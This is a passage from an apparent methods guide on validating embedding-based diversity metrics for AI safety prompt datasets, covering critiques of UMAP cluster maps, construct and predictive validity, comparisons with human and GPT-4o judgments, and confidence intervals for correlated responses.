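The same formula can give a negative result with the original embeddings, so UMAP is not necessarily the cause. A subset is a difficult case because its problems also appear in the collection, which makes νᵢ very small. Garg and colleagues respond that useful comparisons never produce negative values and that only relative differences matter to them. This is a fair defence of ranking datasets by novelty, but not of treating the number as an amount of information.

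The estimate infers density from distances between neighbours, but UMAP discards much of the information about density. Garg and colleagues also scale the reduced vectors to length 1, so that distances correspond to cosine similarity. But UMAP's objective depends on the distances between points, not on where the origin lies, so moving the whole map would change the angles measured from the origin without making the map worse by that objective.

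Their procedure does have sensible safeguards. They put all the datasets in a comparison through UMAP together and average the results over ten runs. They recommend reducing to 8 to 12 dimensions, which should lose less information than reducing to two, and report that the datasets ranked the same with different numbers of dimensions and different encoders. The rankings also matched expectations. For example, HumanEval had low novelty compared with MBPP, a benchmark it is known to resemble. The measure therefore seems to give useful information about how datasets rank, at least for programming problems.

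### Auditing a map of five safety benchmarks

Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, used a map to compare what five collections of safety prompts cover: Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and one from the company Gretel. They concluded that the prompts form six harm categories, with Gretel's prompts concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm.

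They tried two encoders (MiniLM and MPNet), two reduction methods (UMAP and t-SNE) and two distance measures (Euclidean and Mahalanobis), and varied the main setting of each reduction method. They used silhouette scores to choose a combination, and processing time to decide between those with similar scores. The chosen combination of MiniLM, UMAP and Euclidean distance scored 0.470 ± 0.024, and a further run gave 0.472.

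This is double-dipping, because the score used to select the map is also the evidence for its clusters. The paper's description implies that k-means and the silhouette score both used the two-dimensional coordinates. The uncertainty of ±0.024 reflects variation between samples of prompts, but not how much the score rose from choosing the best of several options. An evenly filled square cut into quarters scores about 0.41, and an unclustered map with a longer shape could exceed 0.47, so the score alone is weak evidence of separate groups.

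The number of clusters is also less certain than the conclusion suggests. The elbow method, which looks for the point where adding clusters stops improving the fit much, gave five. The silhouette score peaked at 0.455 with six clusters. Bennion and colleagues thought these results were close enough to support each other, and chose six partly because an existing list of harms led them to expect more categories. They then wrote that the prompts' semantic space "naturally organizes into six distinct harm categories".

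To name each cluster, the researchers gave GPT-4 four of the cluster's prompts and asked it to choose a harm category from Aegis 2.0, or "Other". If the sample had the planned 8,175 prompts, the average cluster contained about 1,360, so four were a very small sample. Repeating the request gave consistent labels, but this shows only that GPT-4 was consistent about the same few prompts.

Prompt length could also explain the clusters. The median was between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in WildGuardMix and Gretel's collection. Bennion and colleagues single out these last two for their focus on particular harms. That apparent focus could partly reflect length or format, especially since length can affect embeddings and MiniLM cuts off very long texts. The researchers also identify length as a possible confounder.

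| Claim | Evidence in the paper | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The collections differ in prompt length | Direct measurement | Already well supported |
| The collections occupy different parts of the map | Map coloured by source | Compare neighbours in the original space, with lengths matched |
| The prompts form distinct groups | Silhouette score on the chosen map | Cluster the original embeddings and compare with unclustered data |
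| There are six groups | One method favours five, another six | Repeat with other seeds, settings and encoders |
| The groups are harm categories | GPT-4 labels for a few prompts per group | Have people label random prompts from every group |
| Related harms are close together | Criminal planning appears next to controlled substances | Measure distances between groups in the original space |

Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that reducing embeddings to two dimensions loses information, that the choice of encoder constrains the result, and that the patterns may not apply to other benchmarks. They used an 85% confidence level instead of the usual 95%, and they warn against applying conclusions about a cluster to individual prompts. However, they do not test whether the clusters exist outside the two-dimensional map.

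The map is still worth following up, because UMAP placed the prompts without using their collection labels. If the collections do occupy different regions, their prompts probably differ in some way, such as subject, length or style. A team that wants to fill a gap in self-harm coverage should first count the prompts with human-checked harm labels. Otherwise it might write hundreds of new prompts to fill an apparent gap that reflects only a difference in length.

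### How to check a map

The most important check is to cluster the original embeddings, calculate the silhouette score from them, and use the map only to display the clusters, with points coloured by cluster. If a cluster's points are scattered over the map, the map does not show that cluster accurately. If they form several separate groups, the gaps between the groups may be artifacts.

Clustering in the original space can also fail, because noise in hundreds of dimensions can hide real groups. Reducing the embeddings to perhaps 10 or 50 dimensions with PCA before clustering is a reasonable compromise if the researcher fixes the number of dimensions in advance. Human labels are better still because they don't come from the map or the encoder.

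The researcher should also redraw the map with at least ten seeds and several settings. In the example from *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, one UMAP run placed points from one class in the middle of another, while a second run with identical settings did not. Conclusions should not rest on features that appear in only some runs. Even a feature that appears in every run could be an artifact, because all runs discard the same kinds of information.

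Neighbour preservation measures how far to trust closeness on the map. For each text, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in the original space and its k nearest on the map, then calculates

neighbour recall = number of texts in both lists / k

If three of ten neighbours appear in both lists, recall is 0.3. This is well above chance, since a random map of 10,000 prompts would have an average recall of about 0.001. Colouring the map by recall can reveal regions where the map is almost useless despite an acceptable average. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* found one large class with a recall close to 0.

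The last check is to send unclustered data through the same pipeline. A researcher can draw as many random vectors as there are real embeddings from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and scale them to length 1 if the real ones have length 1. These vectors form a single smooth cloud with roughly the same overall shape as the real data.

The random data must go through every step, including the search for the best settings and number of clusters. Suppose the real prompts score 0.47 and 100 random datasets have best scores between 0.36 and 0.44. The prompts then have more structure than a smooth cloud, although that structure could still reflect the prompts' length or format. If the random datasets reach 0.50, the score of 0.47 is no evidence of clusters.

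## Validating a metric before relying on it

Researchers usually use an embedding score to support a claim, for example that a new dataset covers more kinds of break-in request than an old one. Validation checks whether the score can support that claim. Researchers state the claim, name the property it concerns, predict how the score should change when that property changes, test the prediction, and report where it fails. They can do most of this before scoring the real data.

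### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

Diversity is just as hard to observe. *Position* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data. The creators used "diverse" to describe properties as different as clothing, verbs and weather. "Diverse weather" meant nine categories in one dataset and three in another. Some creators assumed that a larger dataset would be more diverse.

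Zhao and colleagues recommend defining the property, choosing observable signs of it, and then evaluating the resulting measure for reliability (consistency) and validity. Embedding scores easily pass the simplest reliability check because the same encoder gives the same texts almost the same score every time. But a character count is just as repeatable, and it's a poor measure of diversity. A harder reliability check is to score a second sample collected in the same way.

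AI evaluations in general often lack evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they measured, but only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises reviewers that a metric's popularity does not substitute for evidence of validity.

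*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a framework for judging measures of generated text, treats validity as a property of the inferences a researcher draws from a score, not of the metric itself. Mean pairwise distance can therefore be good for detecting a model that keeps rewording one answer but bad for detecting a dataset made of two prompts copied many times.

### From a claim to a prediction

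Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. They observe that machine-learning researchers often seem to jump from the first level to the third. For the break-in dataset, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Diversity |
| Systematized concept | The number of distinct methods of unlawful entry that the prompts ask about |
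| Measurement instrument | Chamfer distance with a named encoder, on random sets of 500 prompts without exact copies |
| Measurement | 0.31 |

Writing out the systematized concept often exposes a mismatch between the concept and the metric. In this example, if the prompts had labels for method of entry, a researcher could count the methods directly and might not need an embedding metric.

The prediction should specify which changes ought to raise the score, which ought to lower it, and which ought not to affect it. As with the list of nuisance variables, it's best to write this down before scoring anything.

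Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, made sets of four generated sentences and replaced some with paraphrases of others. They expected diversity to fall as the number of paraphrases of the same sentence grew. The scores below are on the paper's scale, where higher means more diverse.

| Contents of the set | Mean pairwise distance | Chamfer distance |
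|---|---|---|
| Four different sentences | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| Two sentences, each in two wordings | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| One sentence in three wordings, plus a different one | 17.5 | 9.5 |

Mean pairwise distance falls as expected, but Chamfer distance rises between the last two rows because every sentence in the middle row has a near-copy and one sentence in the last row doesn't. Chamfer distance gives the right order if the claim is about near-copies, but the wrong one if it's about balance. A researcher who hadn't chosen a claim beforehand could defend either result.

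### Sets with known differences

The most direct test of a metric is to score sets built to differ in the property it should measure. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives this as an example of concurrent validity, and EmbDivBench applies the same idea to whole datasets. If the scores don't separate the sets, either the metric doesn't respond to the property or the sets don't differ in it. Reading a few of the sets should show which.

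The best-known tests of this kind for generated text are in Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). For the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content of the responses as different as they could. They then picked one of their responses and reworded it five times. Both sets use varied words, but only the first has varied content. The prompts were unfinished stories, online comments and three-word openings, with 200 sets for each type.

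In a separate test, Tevet and Berant used language models to generate the responses and checked whether diversity scores rose as temperature increased from 0.2 to 1.2. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words.

They compared several automatic scores with ratings from other crowdworkers, and the table gives the rank correlations. Word variety is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique. The encoder score is the negative of the mean pairwise cosine similarity, so it ranks sets exactly as mean pairwise distance does.

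| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: comments | Temperature: openings | Content: stories | Content: comments | Content: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence encoder | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The encoder clearly beats word variety on content and comes fairly close to the human ratings. Its advantage is larger on a subset that Tevet and Berant chose so that word variety could not predict the label.

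The content correlations are better than they look because, as with the same-or-different labels for GPT-4o's answers, even a perfect score can't exceed about 0.87. With an even split between high- and low-diversity sets, the correlation converts to an AUC for telling them apart:

AUC ≈ 0.5 + correlation/√3

The encoder's 0.77 on stories is therefore an AUC of about 0.94, and its 0.59 on comments is about 0.84.

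Tevet and Berant also released a larger collection called McDiv, with about 2,000 sets for each kind of prompt. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) used McDiv to test a new diversity score that measures how well a language model can predict each response given the others. The paper reports rank correlation and classification accuracy, which is the share of sets on the correct side of the best possible threshold. On the three-word openings, the new score reached a correlation of 0.729 and an accuracy of 0.846, while the sentence encoder reached 0.796 and 0.897.

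The encoder performed well, with a correlation that implies an AUC of about 0.96. Khoriaty and colleagues reused the encoder scores that Tevet and Berant had computed, so this result isn't a new replication. The encoder dates from 2019, and a current one might do better or worse.

Mean pairwise distance did badly on EmbDivBench but does well here, probably because rewording one response five times brings every pair closer together and so lowers the average. None of the low-diversity sets consists of two tight clusters far apart, the arrangement that gets a misleadingly high score from this metric. The result is good evidence for using the metric on a handful of answers to one prompt, but little evidence for using it on a dataset of thousands. The texts are also short and in English, with no refusals or jailbreaks.

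### Why temperature is a weak ground truth

A researcher who relied on the temperature test alone would have picked word variety, the metric that did worst on content. The test is appealing because temperature labels require no annotation.

For a story about a fire next door, one model repeatedly wrote "It was a fire" at low temperature. At high temperature, it produced endings such as "It turned out to be a mechanic." The wording became more varied, apparently in part because the text became less coherent. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form and has less effect on its content.

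Another problem is that raising the temperature makes a model's word choices less predictable, so any measure of unpredictability should automatically rise with it. Khoriaty and colleagues found this with a simpler version of their score. On three-word openings, it tracked temperature better than the sentence encoder did (0.932 against 0.747) but tracked the human-made difference in content worse (0.617 against 0.796).

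The result also depends on which sampling setting is varied. Top-k sampling, another common way to control randomness, limits the model to its k most likely next words. For stories, the encoder score's correlation with k was only 0.17. Temperature is still useful as a basic check, since a diversity score that doesn't rise at all between very low and fairly high temperatures is probably broken.

Human-made labels can also have hidden problems. Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that workers tended to pick their more specific or dramatic story endings to reword. In a sample of 200 story sets, responses in the low-diversity sets were harder for a language model to predict from the prompt alone, and were about 12% shorter on average (46.5 bytes versus 52.7). A score could track either difference instead of diversity and still match the labels, so researchers should check how well length alone predicts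 them.

### Changes that should not matter

A valid score should also stay roughly the same when only nuisance variables change. Zhao and colleagues call this discriminant validity, meaning that measurements of unrelated properties should give unrelated results. The minimal-pair test for choosing an encoder checks this property on pairs of texts. Researchers can also test it on whole datasets by trimming every prompt to the same length, removing list formatting or adding a polite opening sentence.

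How much a metric changes matters more than whether it changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going from 5 to 25 methods of entry raises the Chamfer distance of a test set from 0.20 to 0.28, while adding a polite sentence to every prompt lowers it by 0.05. If the new break-in dataset scores 0.04 higher than the old one, the gap could easily come from a difference in politeness. The researcher could remove the polite sentences from both datasets, try another encoder, or narrow the claim.

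A metric whose value never changes would pass every nuisance test, so these tests are informative only alongside a test with known differences. It also helps to report how well surface features alone perform on the real data, as the safe-prototype audit did with answer length and style.

### Agreement with independent measures

Measures of the same property should agree, which researchers call convergent validity. If they disagree, at least one of them is measuring something else. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are more independent. The Vendi Score, Chamfer distance and mean pairwise distance agreed almost perfectly in part of the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but all three used the same encoder, so they would probably all miss any differences that the encoder fails to capture.

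The experiment's main purpose was to compare 12 diversity metrics with GPT-4o's judgments. Three other models wrote sets of sentences, and every sentence had to include given concepts, such as a dog, a couple and a park. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between two sets, it picked the second 87% of the time, even with the order randomized. They instead had it rate each set from 1 to 5, gave it examples that people had scored, and averaged five ratings per set. They also dropped pairs whose average ratings differed by less than 0.5, so the test covers only fairly clear cases. The table shows how often selected metrics agreed with GPT-4o, broken down by the model that wrote the sentences. Guessing would give 50%, and the margins of error are about 2 points.

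| Metric | GPT-4-turbo | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, variant more sensitive to rare items | 80.7% | 80.8% | 73.2% |
| Vendi Score, standard | 79.3% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Chamfer distance | 80.6% | 78.9% | 71.9% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 76.9% | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| Unique four-word sequences | 64.0% | 69.0% | 61.7% |
| Low word overlap (self-BLEU-3) | 48.4% | 50.7% | 52.7% |

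Embedding metrics did better than word-based ones, with the two Vendi Scores slightly ahead. The differences among the top three are too small to justify choosing one over another.

Much of the gap between the embedding metrics and the word-overlap metric in agreement with GPT-4o comes from deliberately bad text. Half the comparison used fluent sentences, and the other half used nonsense or shuffled words. On fluent sentences from GPT-4-turbo, the word-overlap metric agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time, about as often as mean pairwise distance (72.3%), while Chamfer distance agreed 80.2% of the time. On the bad text, the word-overlap metric's agreement fell to 27.6%. That drop partly reflects the researchers' instruction to GPT-4o not to count nonsense as real diversity.

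On 70 pairs of fluent sets, GPT-4o's agreement with each of five trained annotators averaged 80.6%. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o was not checked against annotators on the bad text.

A metric that agrees with a language-model judge may not agree as well with people, even if the judge does. If a metric agrees with GPT-4o on 80.2% of pairs, and GPT-4o agrees with a person on 80.6% of the same pairs, the metric and the person could agree on anywhere from 61% to nearly 100% of them. If the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the figure is about 68%. Language-model judges also agreed only weakly with each other about diversity in an earlier comparison, so it's worth collecting even a small set of human labels and testing the metric on those directly.

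### How text quality distorts diversity ratings

Human labels need care too, because people tend to rate bad writing as less diverse than it is. Tevet and Berant found this in pilot experiments, where graduate students gave low diversity ratings to varied but poor responses. In the main study, they had each rater write a response to the prompt, rate the quality of one existing response, and then rate diversity, and they told raters to ignore quality in that last step. Asking for one rating of the whole set also worked better than asking about every pair, and it cost a third as much.

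Embedding metrics tend to overstate the diversity of nonsensical text. In the commonsense experiment, the mean pairwise distance between GPT-4-turbo's sentences rose from 26.8 for ordinary sentences to 42.0 for nonsensical ones, and Chamfer distance rose from 20.1 to 35.2. If a validation set mixes good and bad text, human ratings and embedding scores will therefore diverge, even if both track diversity well among good texts.

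The simplest fix is to rate quality separately and compare sets of similar quality, as Zhang and colleagues did. Nonsense still raises the metric's score, so if the real data might contain nonsense, the researcher has to filter for quality before applying the metric.

### Predicting an outcome on held-out data

For safety work, it is often most useful to test whether a score predicts something that matters. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this predictive validity and applies the term in particular to whether an evaluation score predicts performance in deployment. Sometimes there is no established measure to compare a score with, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves such comparisons out of its review for this reason. Dataset coverage is easier to check because researchers can run the prompts and count the failures.

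One way to validate a diversity metric is to build 40 sets of 100 prompts, with no prompt in more than one set. Random sets would all be about equally diverse, so the researcher should draw some from a few narrow topics and others from many. The researcher then runs the model on every set and counts the distinct failures, using half the sets to choose the encoder and metric and the other half for a single final test. With 20 sets in that test, a rank correlation below about 0.45 between the metric and the number of distinct failures is compatible with no relationship.

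The separate final test avoids judging a metric on the same data used to choose it. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that they settled on their formula after seeing its results on the whole benchmark. They then froze the formula, registered their main predictions and tested it on four training stages of one language model. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after instruction training, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The fall agrees with earlier findings that such training reduces diversity, and it's more convincing than the benchmark result because the researchers could no longer adjust the formula.

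A score that fails to predict failures may still describe the data correctly, but it can't support a claim about finding failures. Successful prediction isn't conclusive either. Zhao and colleagues found that 48.5% of the dataset papers tested how well a model performed with the data, and they warn that performance can improve because the model learns shortcuts, without any gain in diversity. The researcher should therefore check whether prompt length or the number of harm categories predicts failures just as well.

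### Uncertainty when responses share a prompt

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reported margin of error can also be far too small if researchers treat every response as independent. Twenty answers to one prompt have a lot in common, so the twentieth adds much less information than the first.

Suppose each prompt has m responses. Each response has a score with variance σ², and any two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of r. The variance of the prompt's average score is

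(1/m²) × [mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first term in the brackets comes from the individual responses, and the second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs that vary together. If the responses were independent, the variance would be σ²/m, so the correlation inflates it by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the total number of responses N by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

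effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

With 1,000 responses, 20 per prompt, and a correlation of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times what it would be if the responses were independent. The sample is therefore as informative as about 149 independent responses. If 12% of the responses are unsafe, the 95% margin of error on that rate is ±5.2 percentage points, compared with ±2.0 under the usual formula, which assumes independence.

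| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Generating five times as many answers to the same 50 prompts barely helps. New prompts help much more.

Resampling whole prompts accounts for the correlation, so researchers don't need to know its value. For a score that averages one value per prompt, such as the similarity among a model's answers to that prompt, a researcher with 50 prompts draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each one. The researcher then recomputes the score and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores is the 95% confidence interval. When two models have answered the same prompts, each resample should use the same drawn prompts for both models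 and record the difference between their scores.

Resampling a dataset with replacement distorts diversity scores computed over the whole dataset. In a resample the size of the original, about 63% of the prompts have an exact copy, which sets their nearest-neighbour distance to 0 and makes the Chamfer distance far too low. It's safer to score random halves of the dataset, drawn without replacement. For a simple average, the spread of those scores around the full-sample value matches the standard error of the full sample, and for other scores it's a reasonable approximation.

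The unit to resample is the largest group whose members share a source. If a dataset has five rewordings of each request, the unit is a request with all its rewordings, unless a team generated the requests from, say, 30 templates, in which case it is a template with everything generated from it.

### What to report, and how much evidence to require

A report that relies on an embedding metric should include:

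- the claim, and a definition of the property specific enough for someone else to label examples
- the encoder's name and version, any instruction given to it, its token limit and the exact formula for the score
- the number of texts and of independent prompts, and what the researchers filtered out
- scores for random pairs and known paraphrases with the same encoder
- the predictions made in advance and the result of every test, including the failures
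- how well length and other surface features do by themselves
- the result with a second encoder suited to the same property
- a confidence interval from resampling whole prompts
- a few of the texts or pairs that the metric scored most wrongly

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests stating that results depend on the chosen measure, and that another measure of the same property might show an effect of a different size or even direction. The conclusion "the new dataset has a higher Chamfer distance with this encoder" is safer than "the new dataset is more diverse", unless the tests support the broader statement.

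Few projects need everything on the list. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no single accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that the evidence required should depend on the claim, how severe errors would be, who would bear them, whether they can be undone, and what the alternatives are. For embedding metrics, that suggests roughly the following, with each row adding to the one before.

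| Use | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Exploring a dataset | Read the nearest neighbours and most extreme texts, and treat any pattern as a hypothesis |
| Choosing or filtering data | Test known differences and nuisance changes on texts from the same source, read a sample of what the filter rejects, and keep the rejected texts |
| Publishing a comparison | Complete the checklist, and compare the metric with human labels or another independent measure |
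| Deciding whether to deploy a model | Show that the score predicts failures of that model on held-out prompts, have someone outside the team review the evidence, and test the model's behaviour directly |

Using the same encoder and formula on both datasets isn't enough for a published comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about comparing attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if one dataset contains short questions and the other contains long jailbreaks that the encoder cuts off, the same code measures different things in each.

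In deployment decisions, a strong result on one test shouldn't make up for a serious failure on another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns against averaging such results into one risk score. When the evidence fits several explanations, the paper recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. For example, if a higher diversity score could mean new kinds of attack or just longer prompts, a team shouldn't release a model just because it passed a "more diverse" test set.
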